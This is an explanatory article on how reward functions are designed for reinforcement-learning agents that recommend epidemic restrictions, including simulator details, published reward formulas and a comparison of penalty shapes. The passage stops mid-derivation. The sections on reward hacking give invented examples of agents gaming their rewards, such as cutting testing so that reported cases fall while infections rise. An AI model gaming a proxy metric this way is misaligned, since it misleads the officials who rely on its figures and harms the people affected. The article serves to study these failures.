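# Reward design in reinforcement-learning systems for epidemic control, and how agents exploit it

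## How a learning agent is set up to recommend epidemic restrictions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn it a high score. Researchers have applied it to epidemics, mostly since COVID-19, by having the agent run through a simulated outbreak many times and decide on restrictions, such as whether to close schools that week or how strictly to lock down a city. The agent's policy is the rule it learns for choosing actions based on what it observes, and its reward function is the formula that scores it at each time step.

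The field is small. Bolshov and Chumachenko (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for policymaking in epidemic control*, searched the literature up to December 2025 and found thirteen studies in which an agent trained with neural networks picks restrictions. Six of the simulators were compartmental models, six were agent-based models and one mixed the two. (The search terms leaned towards agent-based work, so compartmental models are probably more common in the wider literature than that even split suggests.)

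### The simulated epidemic

A compartmental model sorts a whole population into a few boxes and uses equations to move people between them. The common version has four: susceptible people can catch the disease, exposed people carry it but can't yet pass it on, infectious people can, and removed people have recovered or died. With $N$ people in all, the flows are

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\sigma E,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\sigma E-\rho I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\rho I$$

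Here $\beta$ is the transmission rate, $1/\sigma$ is the average time a person spends exposed, and $1/\rho$ is the average time a person spends infectious. Restrictions work by lowering $\beta$. The model runs quickly but treats everyone in a compartment as alike.

An agent-based model simulates each person separately, with a home, a job or school, and a daily routine in which they meet and infect others. The "agents" here are the simulated people, not the learning program. Among the studies that Bolshov and Chumachenko describe, one simulates 500 people on a small grid and another simulates more than 10 million in models of Beijing and of King County in the United States. Closing schools in such a model removes particular contacts between particular children, which four equations can't represent. An agent-based model also takes far more computing than the equations, and the learning program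 may need to learn from thousands of simulated epidemics.

Either kind of model has a basic reproduction number, $R_0$, the average number of people whom one infectious person infects when everyone else is still susceptible. In the equations above, it equals $\beta/\rho$. Once some people are immune or restrictions are in force, epidemiologists use the effective reproduction number instead, and the epidemic shrinks when that number is below 1. Published simulations of pandemic influenza have used an $R_0$ of 1.8 or 2.4, while a simulation of the 2022 COVID-19 outbreaks in Shanghai and Changchun used 7.5 to 8.5. The restrictions an agent recommends have to cut transmission by about 58% before a new epidemic starts to shrink if $R_0$ is 2.4, and by almost 88% if it is 8.

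Hospital admissions for COVID-19 usually lag infection by a week or more. Suppose, for illustration, that the lag is ten days and that infections double every five days. On the day a lockdown begins, the people entering hospital caught the virus when daily infections were a quarter of their present level. Daily admissions will therefore quadruple even if the lockdown stops all transmission at once. Similarly, admissions stay low for a while after restrictions end, even if infections are rising fast.

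### Once round the learning loop

*EpidemiOptim* (Colas, Rouillon and colleagues, 2020) presents a software toolbox that connects epidemic models to learning algorithms. Its test case is the Paris region, with 12.3 million people. The epidemic model adds two compartments to the usual four, one for undetected cases without symptoms and one for hospital patients.

At the start of each simulated week, the agent receives the share of the population in each of the six boxes, whether a lockdown is in force and whether one was before, the current level of transmission and the costs run up so far. No real health ministry has information this good, because nobody can count the exposed. Some researchers therefore withhold it from the agent. In a simulator by Kompella and colleagues, the agent gets only test results and hospital numbers.

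The agent then decides for or against a partial lockdown for the coming week. (Most of the other studies offer several stages of restriction, from none to full lockdown.) The simulator runs forward seven days and produces a new state. Transmission falls in four steps over consecutive weeks of lockdown and rises through the same steps once the lockdown is lifted, so one week of restrictions achieves fairly little by itself.

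The agent receives the reward along with the new state. Colas and colleagues write the reward as a cost to minimise, which is equivalent to maximising its negative. One part of the cost is deaths, which they set at 0.5% of the people in the removed box. The other is lost economic output in euros, from workers who are ill or dead and from workers whom the lockdown keeps at home. The agent then chooses again, and the cycle repeats for a simulated year. Each simulated year is one episode, after which the simulator resets and starts a new epidemic.

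The algorithm adjusts the policy between choices. In the most common family of methods, a neural network estimates the total reward that will follow each available action in the current state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, occasionally tries others, and corrects the network as rewards come in. Other methods adjust the policy directly, with or without such estimates.

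Wu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, give the standard statement of what all this adjusting is for. Written out term by term, with lower-case letters to keep rewards and states apart from the boxes of the epidemic model, the quantity to maximise is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T \;\big|\; \pi,\, s_0\,\big]$$

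Here $\pi$ is the policy and $J(\pi)$ is its value; the algorithm searches for the policy with the largest $J$. The episode starts in state $s_0$. The reward after the first action is $r_1$, the reward after the second is $r_2$, and so on up to $r_T$, where $T$ is the number of time steps (52 for a year of weekly decisions). The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the ways an episode could turn out by chance if the agent follows $\pi$ throughout. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

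The discount factor, $\gamma$, sets how much the agent values future outcomes relative to immediate ones. With weekly steps and $\gamma = 0.9$, a death ten weeks from now weighs about 35% as much as a death this week; with $\gamma = 0.99$ it weighs about 90%. A lockdown costs money straight away and saves lives weeks later, so a low $\gamma$ biases the agent against lockdowns, whatever value the designers place on a life. This bias follows from the discounting formula alone. Bolshov and Chumachenko also worry that an agent trained on short-term reward signals may fail to learn the connection between a restriction and its delayed effect.

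Real epidemics don't stop when a simulated episode ends. If the agent can tell that the year is nearly over, it has no incentive to react to a surge in the final weeks, because the resulting deaths won't count towards its total reward. Colas and colleagues recommend hiding both the date and the end signal from the agent, so that it behaves as though the epidemic will continue.

The objective contains nothing except $r$, so the agent will avoid a harm that is missing from the reward formula only if that harm happens to rise and fall with something in the formula.

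### Why the reward is a proxy

A health authority presumably wants few deaths, people in work, and a public that will still cooperate next month. These goals have no common unit, but the agent needs a single number each week, so someone has to decide how much each goal counts relative to the others. *Empowering Epidemic Response* (Liu, Liu and Liu, 2026) describes a study that made this choice explicit by valuing a lost year of healthy life at 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 dollars and training an agent at each value. Most designers are less explicit and add health harms to economic costs using weights they choose. Liu and colleagues warn that badly chosen weights, or bad estimates of the damage, can lead the agent to miss better compromises.

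Several of the quantities are also hard to measure. Eleven of the thirteen studies in Bolshov and Chumachenko weigh the severity of the epidemic against some social or economic harm, but most of them represent the economic part with a penalty for how strict or how long the restrictions are, instead of measuring lost income. Public consent is represented even less well. Most of the models hold compliance fixed or reduce it to a penalty in the reward. If compliance is fixed, the simulated population follows restrictions as readily in the tenth month of a lockdown as in the first.

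Case counts depend on who gets tested and how quickly the results come in. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, compared published figures with their own estimates of infection among travellers arriving without symptoms. Their estimates came from running Eva, a system that chose which travellers to test at the Greek border in 2020. They examined whether published figures on cases, deaths and testing could identify the countries where more than 0.5% of such travellers carried the virus. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, four models built on those figures scored between 0.504 and 0.523. Published case counts also lagged behind infection among travellers, most often by nine days. These results show that an official statistic can be a poor measure of what someone wants to control, though they don't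 make national case counts worthless at home, because travellers aren't a cross-section of their countries.

Bastani and colleagues could in theory have computed the best cut-off for requiring a negative test from a country's travellers by weighing infected arrivals against lost tourism. But they found it hard to get officials to say how much weight each should get, and the officials preferred to keep some flexibility.

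For these reasons, the reward used in training is a proxy reward, meaning that it stands in for what the designers want. To find out whether training on the proxy did any harm, experimenters judge the trained agent by a second, fuller score called the true reward. They can do this because the simulator records every infection, including those the agent never observes. Despite its name, the true reward is also a score the experimenters choose, and it can leave things out.

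### Names for the failures

Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward. Both halves are necessary. An agent that has simply learned badly, and scores poorly on both, isn't hacking anything. An invented example:

The agent is trained on a proxy reward that subtracts deaths and lost wages, while the true reward also subtracts missed schooling. Because training doesn't penalize missed schooling, the agent keeps schools shut all year, and the true reward falls.

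Experimenters have tested a case of this kind by leaving a political cost out of the training reward.

Metric gaming is reward hacking by way of a measurement. A quantity such as intensive-care occupancy or reported cases looks good, and the outcome it is supposed to stand for does not. Again invented:

The reward penalises reported cases, and the agent also controls the testing budget. The agent cuts testing, so reported cases fall while infections rise.

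Threshold fluctuation means repeated swings of restrictions or infections around a cut-off built into the reward or the decision rule. This is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, and researchers who report such swings may call them something else or nothing at all. For instance:

The reward function penalizes the agent heavily whenever patients need more than 100 intensive care beds, and lightly for each week of lockdown. The agent locks down at 95 beds, reopens at 70, and repeats the cycle every few weeks.

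Such swings are not necessarily reward hacking. If the true reward does not penalize disruption, switching back and forth may be the best policy under that reward too. Whether the policy counts as a failure then depends on how the people living under it would judge it.

### The agent proposes, officials decide

Researchers generally offer these systems as policy support. The agent recommends restrictions, and officials choose whether to impose them. *What If…?* (Mannarini, Posa and colleagues, 2022) describes one such system. The user sets the balance between viral transmission and unemployment, and the agent recommends a month of restrictions for a given country, moving each measure by at most one step a week. Human review guards against recommendations that look absurd, but it is weaker against metric gaming, because the figures officials see may be the ones that no longer reflect real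 conditions.

Hardly any of these agents have been used in a real epidemic. Kwak, Ling and Hui (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning approaches for global public health strategies for COVID-19 pandemic*, used real data from 216 countries and territories, but compared their agent's advice with lockdowns and travel bans that governments had already imposed. Wu and colleagues looked for real lockdowns or mobility restrictions based solely on reinforcement learning and found none. A year later, Bolshov and Chumachenko still listed trials during live outbreaks as future work. Neither review rules out that a ministry consulted such a tool without disclosing it.

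A team in the Spanish region of Valencia used a different technique to recommend restrictions. Its program, which won a pandemic-response competition run by the XPRIZE foundation, generates up to ten intervention plans for policy makers to choose from, according to Valencia IA4COVID's *Qualitative Phase 2 Document*. XPRIZE credits the team with helping the regional government predict a surge and respond to it. The team's own summary, *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19*, describes a deep-learning forecaster and a tool for finding good trade-offs, and doesn't mention reinforcement learning.

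The clearest real deployment is Eva, which worked at all 40 Greek points of entry from August 6 to November 1, 2020. It allocated COVID-19 tests among arriving travellers by itself, within budgets the government set. Bastani and colleagues estimate that in the peak season it caught 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. For restrictions, Eva only identified countries whose travellers might need a negative test before arrival, and the Greek COVID-19 taskforce and the prime minister's office decided whether to require one. They imposed this rule on ten countries that summer, and it cut non-essential travel by roughly 39%. Eva's task was also much easier to learn than recommending lockdowns, because laboratories returned each result within 48 hours and a positive test was very nearly what the designers wanted to count.

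## What published systems reward and penalise

Of the thirteen rewards in Bolshov and Chumachenko's review, eleven balance the epidemic against social or economic harm, and two score infections alone. Among the eleven, five penalise the strictness of restrictions, three economic costs, two "socio-economic" costs and one lost mobility. These rewards are more alike than their labels suggest, because strictness often stands in for economic cost. One study adds a psychological burden that grows with strictness, and two add a small penalty whenever the restriction stage changes.

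The review has gaps that matter here. The reviewers found 512 records, ten of which qualified, and added three studies from reference lists. They searched only four databases, with terms that lean towards agent-based work, and the thirteen studies do not include the EpidemiOptim toolbox, for example. They did not assess the studies' quality, which is normal for a review that only maps a field. They recorded each study's algorithm, reward, calibration and results, but not whether anyone checked the trained agent for reward hacking. They never mention reward hacking, so readers cannot tell from the review how many of the thirteen teams checked for it.

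The published rewards fall into a handful of families, and some systems mix two of them.

### Weighted sums

The plainest design multiplies each harm by a weight and adds up the results:

$$r_t=-\left(w_h h_t+w_c c_t\right)$$

Here $h_t$ is the health harm during time step $t$, such as new infections or deaths, $c_t$ is the cost of restrictions, and $w_h$ and $w_c$ are the weights. The weights affect which policy is best only through their ratio. The ratio $w_c/w_h$ is the most health harm the agent should accept to avoid one unit of restriction cost.

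Liu and colleagues describe an early example by Khadilkar and others, in which the agent locks down or opens each of 100 simulated regions. The penalty weights are 1.0 for a day of lockdown in one region, 1.0 for an infected person and 2.5 for a death. How readily the agent should lock down depends on the units. If the formula counts individual people, closing a region for a day is worth it to prevent a single infection, so the agent should lock down in response to almost any threat of infection. If each term is a share of its maximum, closing every region for a day is penalised as heavily as infecting the entire population, so the agent should hardly ever do it.

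Other teams reward economic activity instead of penalising restrictions. Ohi and colleagues let the agent cut movement by 0%, 25% or 75%. Each person who can still move adds between 0.8 and 1 to the simulated economy, infectious and dead people add nothing, and the reward subtracts a penalty for deaths. An uncontrolled epidemic therefore harms the economy in this design, which isn't true of a reward that only penalises strictness. An and colleagues, who studied bans on travel between cities, measured the economy by retail sales and weighed it against deaths and the cost of treating patients. Song and colleagues used the gap between how much people wanted to travel and how much the restrictions let them.

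Changing the weights in a reward can substantially change the policy. Bolshov and Chumachenko summarise an experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained an agent with different reward priorities. When the reward prioritised health or the economy, the agent kept strict lockdowns until infections had fallen to a safe level. When it prioritised psychological burden, the agent chose minimal restrictions. Balancing all the factors produced a fairly lenient policy that kept some restrictions.

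A weighted sum leaves out any harm that has no term. It also leaves out who bears the harm, unless the designers add terms for separate groups. Without such terms, a hundred infections in one care home receive the same penalty as a hundred spread across a country. A large enough improvement on one term can also offset any loss on another.

### PandemicSimulator and its capacity term

A capacity term charges the agent only when hospital or intensive-care demand exceeds a limit. With $n_t$ patients, a capacity of $C$ and a weight $a$, a typical version is

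$$r_t^{\text{capacity}}=-a\max\left(\frac{n_t-C}{C},\,0\right)$$

The term is zero up to $C$ patients and grows linearly above that. Designers usually combine it with a penalty for restrictions, because an agent whose reward contained only this term could lock down forever.

*Reinforcement Learning for Optimization of COVID-19 Mitigation Policies* (Kompella, Capobianco and colleagues, 2020) used such a term in PandemicSimulator, an agent-based model by researchers at Sony AI, the University of Texas at Austin and Sapienza University of Rome. Later reward-hacking experiments reuse this simulator, so how it works affects much of the evidence.

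The standard version simulates a town of 1,000 people with 300 homes, five offices, one school, some shops and hair salons, and one hospital with room for ten patients. The ages follow the US population. People move between these places hour by hour according to their routines, and each contact with an infectious person carries a risk. The probability that a susceptible person catches the virus on a given day is

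$$P=1-\prod_{k}(1-q_k)$$

where the product runs over that day's contacts with infectious people and $q_k$ is how readily person $k$ spreads the virus. The average $q_k$ is 0.03, so ten such contacts give about a 26% chance of infection.

An episode lasts 120 simulated days. Each day the agent can raise or lower the restriction stage by one, or leave it unchanged. The five stages run from 0 (no restrictions) to 4 (the strictest), and each sets rules on things such as masks, gatherings, distancing and which businesses may open.

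The agent sees only the current stage, test results and hospital numbers. The daily testing rate is 2% for people without symptoms, 30% for people with symptoms and 100% for the critically ill. Kompella and colleagues call these rates their best guess. In a run without restrictions, the agent's figures were too low and arrived late. A second network, which estimates future reward, receives the true infection counts during training, but the network that picks the stage never does.

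With the paper's weights filled in, the reward for each day is

$$r_t=-0.4\max\left(\frac{n_t-C}{C},\,0\right)-0.1\,\frac{g_t^{1.5}}{4^{1.5}}-0.02\,|g_t-g_{t-1}|$$

where $n_t$ is the number of people in critical condition, $C$ is the hospital capacity of ten and $g_t$ is the stage.

The first term costs the agent 0.04 a day for each patient above ten. Twenty critical patients cost 0.4 a day.

The second term represents economic damage. Its daily penalty is 0, 0.0125, 0.035, 0.065 and 0.1 for stages 0 to 4, so a day at the strictest stage incurs the same penalty as a day with two and a half patients over capacity. Because the exponent is above 1, each further stage adds more to the penalty than the last. Two days at stage 2 incur a total of 0.07, while a day at stage 4 followed by a day at stage 0 incurs 0.1, before any penalty for switching. If both patterns controlled the epidemic equally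 well, the steady one would incur the smaller penalty under this term.

The third term is the switching penalty, 0.02 for each stage moved.

Kompella and colleagues call their mapping from stages to costs arbitrary and say that real policy makers would replace it with the economic costs of the actual stages. The health outcomes missing from the formula matter at least as much. It leaves out deaths and infections, and it counts critical illness only from the eleventh patient, so the agent is penalised no more for nine critical patients than for none. The agent therefore gains from running the hospital nearly full if that allows a looser stage. The same threshold can also make it alternate between tighter and looser restrictions as the number of critical patients moves around the limit.

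For comparison, the team wrote several fixed strategies. Three jump from stage 0 to stage 4 once ten people are infected and stay there for 30 days. The first then reopens all at once, the second spends five days at each intermediate stage, and the third spends ten. Two more imitate what Sweden and Italy did early in the pandemic. The Swedish strategy has two mild stages, and the Italian one has five, some much stricter.

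With no restrictions, everyone in the town caught the virus, infections peaked around day 25 and critical cases went far above the hospital's capacity. Of the hand-written strategies, the slowest reopening led to the fewest deaths. A second wave followed as soon as the reopening reached stage 0, but the hospital coped. The Italian-style strategy led to fewer deaths than the Swedish-style one and only a slightly longer epidemic, though this comparison leaves out the economic cost.

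After about a million training steps, the learned policy beat the slowest reopening on every measure the team plotted, averaged over 30 runs. The results are plotted without a table of figures, so the size of the gains is hard to state. Bolshov and Chumachenko list lower infection peaks, fewer deaths and a better total reward among the gains. The policy also carried over to a town of 10,000 people. It paused at stage 2 before reopening schools, which held down the second wave, and it briefly oscillated between stages 3 and 4 around day 40. Kompella and colleagues conclude that learned policies also beat the government-style strategies, but their detailed comparison is with the slow reopening.

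Deaths fell even though the reward doesn't count them. In this simulator, critically ill people are more likely to die once the hospital is full, so keeping it below capacity also reduces deaths.

The team calibrated the simulator by adjusting only one number, the average spread rate, until simulated deaths peaked after about 30 days, as deaths had in Sweden. The value they chose, 0.03, was the highest they tried.

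Some designers add deaths to a capacity term. According to Liu and colleagues, Khatami and Gopalappa studied two neighbouring jurisdictions with four levels of lockdown. They trained one set of agents on economic burden and hospital capacity, and another on those two plus the number of deaths.

### Distance from a target

A designer can also pick a desired value for some quantity and charge the agent for straying from it:

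$$r_t=-|x_t-x^{*}|$$

Here $x_t$ might be the number of hospital patients or the effective reproduction number, and $x^{*}$ is the target. None of the labels in Bolshov and Chumachenko's table of rewards suggests a design of this form, but they are too brief to rule one out.

If the target isn't zero, the formula penalises being ten patients below it as much as being ten above it, so the agent has a reason to let the epidemic grow whenever the number of patients is below the target. A capacity term avoids this by penalising only numbers above the limit. An effective reproduction number of 1 means that infections are holding steady, whether at 100 a day or at 10,000 a day, so a reward that only tracks distance from 1 gives both situations the same score. It also leaves out the burden of the restrictions, unless the designer adds a separate term.

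### Counting infections and nothing else

In Libin, Moonens and colleagues (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning for large-scale epidemic control*, the agent decides each week whether to close schools during an influenza pandemic in Great Britain. The model divides the country into 379 districts and each district's population into four age groups. The reward is the week's loss of susceptible people:

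$$r_t=-(S_t-S_{t+1})$$

where $S_t$ is the number of people who haven't yet caught the virus at the start of week $t$. If later rewards count in full, the weekly terms cancel when added up, and the total for an epidemic of $T$ weeks is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r_t=-(S_0-S_T)$$

The reward is minus the number of people who ever caught the virus, so the agent gains nothing by delaying an infection unless the delay prevents it altogether. It also gains nothing by flattening the peak, though a lower peak could reduce the strain on hospitals.

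The reward formula doesn't include lost schooling, but Libin and colleagues limit closures to a budget of two, four or six weeks per district. Once the budget is used up, an order to close has no effect. Within the budget, a week of closure carries no penalty, so the agent should use it even for a tiny reduction in infections. The formula also counts infections at every age equally, although the danger of influenza varies with age.

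This study checked its learning algorithm unusually well. In a version of the model without randomness, a closure plan for one district is a list of open and closed weeks. The epidemics lasted at most 25 weeks, so there are about 245,000 ways to place up to six closures, few enough for a computer to try them all. The team found the best plan this way for ten districts, two values of $R_0$ and all three budgets. They then trained agents in the version with randomness and ran each learned policy 1,000 times. The learned policies matched the best plans throughout. In a larger experiment on eleven districts in Cornwall and Devon, one policy controlling all the districts together prevented more infections than eleven policies trained separately, especially at the lower $R_0$ of 1.8.

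Bolshov and Chumachenko found one other reward of this type. Samadi and colleagues had agents weaken the links in an artificial contact network, within a fixed budget, to reduce the average probability of infection. With five agents on a network of 50 people, the probability fell from 0.728 to 0.488.

### Rewards that depend on what happened last week

All the formulas so far score one time step, or at most a change from the step before. A designer who objects to two weeks of lockdown in a row, but not to one week, needs a reward with some memory. A reward machine supplies it. The machine has a small number of states, such as "locked down last week", and moves between them when certain events occur:

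$$u_{t+1}=\delta(u_t,\ell_t),\qquad r_t=\sigma(u_t,\ell_t)$$

Here $u_t$ is the machine's current state, $\ell_t$ is the latest event, $\delta$ is the rule for moving to the next state, and $\sigma$ gives the reward. The agent observes the machine's state along with the epidemic, so it can take the past into account.

*Decentralized Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Reward Machines* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2021) assigns one agent to each of Italy's 20 regions in a four-week simulation. Every day, each agent chooses between no restrictions, social distancing, control of travel to and from neighbouring regions, and a lockdown. The model estimates that a tenth of a region's hospital patients are in intensive care, and it classes the region's situation as severe when those patients fill at least half of its intensive-care beds. All the regions start above that threshold.

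Each Monday, the machine classifies the past week by how severe the situation was and how much of it the region spent in lockdown. Two consecutive severe weeks, or two consecutive weeks of lockdown, put the region into a sink state, which it can't leave and which counts as failure.

Bolshov and Chumachenko compared their agents with an existing rule that imposes a lockdown whenever a region's hospitals are too full. Agents that learned from their own region and its immediate neighbours achieved a total reward 119% higher than the rule did. With these agents, one region out of 20 failed to meet the goals, compared with 13 under the rule.

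The count of regions is much more informative than the percentage gain in score. Suppose the rule scored 10 and the agents scored 21.9, a gain of 119%. If the designers had added 100 to every run's score, the scores would be 110 and 121.9, a gain of about 11%, with the same outcomes for people in Italy. Even the count is biased towards the agents, because the older rule wasn't designed to avoid two consecutive weeks of lockdown.

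The way designers define a reward machine's states determines what it leaves out. If a week counted as a lockdown week only when all seven days were under lockdown, an agent could reopen every Sunday and never fail. This possibility follows from the way such machines sort weeks into types, but nobody has reported the behaviour in Hu and colleagues' system. Hu and colleagues also used a discount factor of 0.9 with daily steps, so a reward on the last of the 28 days carried about 6% of the weight of one on the first.

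### Weights that adjust themselves

The system H2-MARL, by Luo and colleagues (2025), sets daily limits on movement between townships in four Chinese cities. Its reward weighs strain on hospitals against lost mobility, and the weights change as the epidemic develops:

$$r_t=-\left(w_{h,t}\,h_t+w_{m,t}\,m_t\right)$$

According to Bolshov and Chumachenko, the system computes the weights with the entropy weight method, a statistical technique for combining several measurements into one score. In its textbook form, the method takes $n$ recorded values of each measurement $j$ and turns them into shares $p_{ij}$ that add up to 1. It then calculates

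$$e_j=-\frac{1}{\ln n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{ij}\ln p_{ij},\qquad w_j=\frac{1-e_j}{\sum_k(1-e_k)}$$

A measurement that hardly changes has nearly equal shares, so $e_j$ is close to 1 and its weight is close to zero. The measurement that varies most gets the most weight.

An objective can be important without varying much. If hospitals were equally overwhelmed for ten days while mobility went up and down, the textbook formula, applied to those days, would give hospital strain no weight. The review doesn't suggest that this happened in H2-MARL. It describes the weights as following whichever objective is more critical at the time, so Luo and colleagues may have adapted the method. Either way, a formula that doesn't account for what happens to patients has replaced the designers' judgement about how much a full hospital matters.

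In the reported results, the agents preserved about 63% of normal mobility in Guangzhou and reduced hospital strain by 25.9% compared with an existing learning system. Across the four cities, they reached zero new cases while keeping 56% to 63% of mobility. But the reward includes only two harms, and adjusting their weights can't make it account for any others.

### How designers choose the weights

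Few published studies give reasons for their reward weights. Kompella and colleagues give the capacity term a weight of 0.4 and the stage cost 0.1 without saying why. Epidemiologists on the team vetted the simulator's settings, but the paper doesn't mention a similar check on the reward. The weights may reflect expert judgement, or the team may have tried several and kept the ones that produced sensible policies. Choosing weights by trial is reasonable, but the important decision is then someone's judgement of what counts as a sensible policy, which goes unrecorded. Bolshov and Chumachenko name the method that computes H2-MARL's weights but give no reasons for the weights in the other studies.

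Liu and colleagues describe one exception, the study by Nguyen and Prokopenko that put a price on a year of healthy life. Health economists call the score they used net health benefit, and its usual form is

$$\text{net health benefit}=D-\frac{c}{\lambda}$$

where $D$ is the number of healthy life years the restrictions save, $c$ is what the restrictions cost and $\lambda$ is the price of one year. At the lowest price in the study, 10,000 dollars, a restriction that costs a million dollars has to save 100 years of healthy life to be worthwhile, and at the highest, 100,000 dollars, it has to save ten. Readers can disagree with any of these prices, but at least they can see what they are disagreeing with.

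Some teams vary the reward weights to see how much the results depend on them. Du and colleagues varied the balance between health and the economy in simulations of Changchun and Shanghai, and Bolshov and Chumachenko describe the results as robust. Wan and colleagues produced a range of policies for different trade-offs. Such tests can't show which weights are right or whether the reward is missing a term.

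### Why beating a baseline says little about the reward

According to Bolshov and Chumachenko, every study in their review found that the learned policies outperformed the alternatives. Where the comparison uses the training reward, this result is not evidence that the reward was well designed.

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the total that a policy $\pi$ can expect under the training reward $r$. If training succeeds, it finds a policy $\hat\pi$ that is at least as good on this measure as any baseline $\pi_b$ available to the agent:

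$$J_r(\hat\pi)\ge J_r(\pi_b)$$

An agent would outscore governments on any reward function it was trained to maximise, even a harmful one. If it were trained to maximise infections, for example, it would cause more of them than any government's policy. A win on the training reward therefore shows that the learning algorithm worked, but not that the outcome is desirable.

PandemicSimulator's reward does not count deaths, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a baseline holds the town at stage 3 for 60 days, a learned policy holds it at stage 2 for the same period, and there are never more than ten critical patients under either. The baseline scores about −3.9 and the learned policy about −2.1, even if four people die under the learned policy and two under the baseline.

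Libin and colleagues' exhaustive search is rigorous but has the same limitation. It ranked closure plans by the number of infections they prevented, which is also what the agent was trained to reduce. The search proves that the agent found the best plan by that measure, but it would not have revealed any serious harm that the measure left out.

Many baselines are also easy to beat. The slow reopening in PandemicSimulator has 30 days of lockdown and then eases restrictions in ten-day steps, but nobody tuned those lengths to the reward. A fairer test of the algorithm would search for the best lengths under the same reward and compare the agent with the resulting schedule. Samadi and colleagues compared their trained agents with untrained ones.

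Some studies report results outside the reward, which are more useful than reward scores because readers can judge them whatever the reward function was. Shuvo and colleagues gave only reward scores, with no direct figures for infections or deaths. Guo and colleagues reported that in a simulation of King County without vaccines, their agent ended the epidemic in 41 days with six days of lockdown, and infections peaked below 30 cases. Less adaptive strategies had peaks of between 1,447 and 1,857. However, such comparisons cover only what the simulator represents. PandemicSimulator tracks infections, contacts and locations, but not wages or mental health, so an agent could do great damage to both and still do very well on every measure the simulator produces.

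## Why a cut-off in the reward can make restrictions switch on and off

A cut-off at hospital capacity changes how much reward the agent can gain by keeping infections low, and the effect depends on the shape of the penalty.

### Three penalties around one limit

A designer can build a bed limit into a reward with the capacity term from the last section (the "growing" penalty below), with a penalty on distance from a target set at the limit, or with a fixed penalty for any day above the limit. With 100 beds, all three weights set to 1 and distance measured as a share of capacity, the daily penalties are:

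| Patients needing a bed | Fixed | Growing | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 269 | 1 | 1.69 | 1.69 |

Like the capacity term, the fixed penalty is the same at an occupancy of 40 as at 100, so if the reward also penalizes restrictions, the agent gains nothing by keeping occupancy at the lower level.

The 101st patient triggers the whole fixed penalty and the next 168 add nothing, so an agent that can't avoid a breach benefits from a lower peak only if that ends the breach sooner. The penalty that grows with the excess rewards a lower peak, but it is light for small breaches. With the weights in PandemicSimulator, the penalty for a day at 5% over capacity is 0.02, a fifth of the penalty for a day at the strictest stage of restrictions.

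The distance penalty lowers the agent's reward when beds are empty. Beregi and Parag (2025), in *Optimal algorithms for controlling infectious diseases in real time*, use a version of it with a target of 5,000 new infections a day. At each review, their program, which isn't a trained agent, simulates every available restriction about two weeks ahead and picks the one with the best expected reward. Each infection above or below the target lowers the reward by 0.00026, and a day of full lockdown lowers it by 0.15. A day with no infections therefore lowers it by 1.3, nearly nine times as much as a day of lockdown. Setting the target to zero would remove this problem, and Beregi and Parag note that a zero target represents a policy of elimination.

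Published rewards often combine a sudden jump with a gradual increase. Arango and Pelov (2020), in *COVID-19 Pandemic Cyclic Lockdown Optimization Using Reinforcement Learning*, penalise their agent 0.1 for each day of lockdown and nothing for intensive-care use until it is more than 5% above a limit of 1,400 beds. The penalty then jumps to a set amount and grows with the excess. They describe the goal as keeping bed use as close as possible to the limit, but their formula never penalises empty beds. Instead, the lockdown penalty pushes occupancy up.

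The reward in *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (Iannucci, Barmpounakis and colleagues, 2025) penalizes restrictions and every occupied intensive-care bed, starting with the first. Above a limit of several thousand occupied beds, a large fixed penalty replaces both of these penalties.

### A hospital with 100 beds

The following numbers are an illustration, not a model of any real place. A hospital has 100 beds. Demand for them doubles every 7 days when the town is open and halves every 14 days under lockdown, and any change in restrictions takes 10 days to affect demand. During that delay, demand in an open town grows by a factor of

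$$2^{10/7}\approx 2.69$$

If the agent waits to lock down until all 100 hospital beds are full, demand peaks at 269 beds and stays above capacity for 30 days, ten while demand rises and twenty while it falls. To stay within capacity, the agent has to lock down when about $100/2.69\approx 37$ beds are in use.

The margin was smaller for COVID-19. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) reports that confirmed cases in Europe doubled every three days on average before governments intervened, and that restrictions typically took at least nine days to show an effect. In nine days, cases could grow eightfold. With three-day doubling and the same ten-day delay, the hospital's trigger would be about ten beds.

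Why would the agent let demand climb as far as 37 beds in the first place? Count the days. Over $T$ days with $L$ days of lockdown, ignoring immunity and the delay at either end, the number of times demand doubles is

$$k=\frac{T-L}{7}-\frac{L}{14},\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\frac{2}{3}T-\frac{14}{3}k$$

If demand ends where it started, $k=0$ and the town spends two thirds of its days in lockdown. The level of demand doesn't appear in the formula, so holding it around 12 beds takes as much lockdown as holding it around 100. But each doubling of demand from start to end cuts lockdown by 4.7 days. Over 120 days, letting demand rise from 12.5 beds to 100 cuts lockdown from 80 days to 66. Under a fixed or growing penalty, the agent gains those 14 open days without being penalised, and an agent that discounts the future also has a reason to take its open days early.

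If the reward instead penalises every occupied bed, the agent can gain by bringing demand down further. Going from 100 beds to 12.5 takes 14 extra days of lockdown once. After that, the agent avoids the penalty on nearly 90 beds every day, with no more lockdown than before. Whether this raises the total reward depends on the weights and on how long the epidemic lasts.

Gros and Gros (2020), in *The economics of stop-and-go epidemic control*, prove the general version of the two-thirds result. While most people are still susceptible, infections $I$ follow

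$$\tau\,\frac{d\ln I}{dt}=g-1$$

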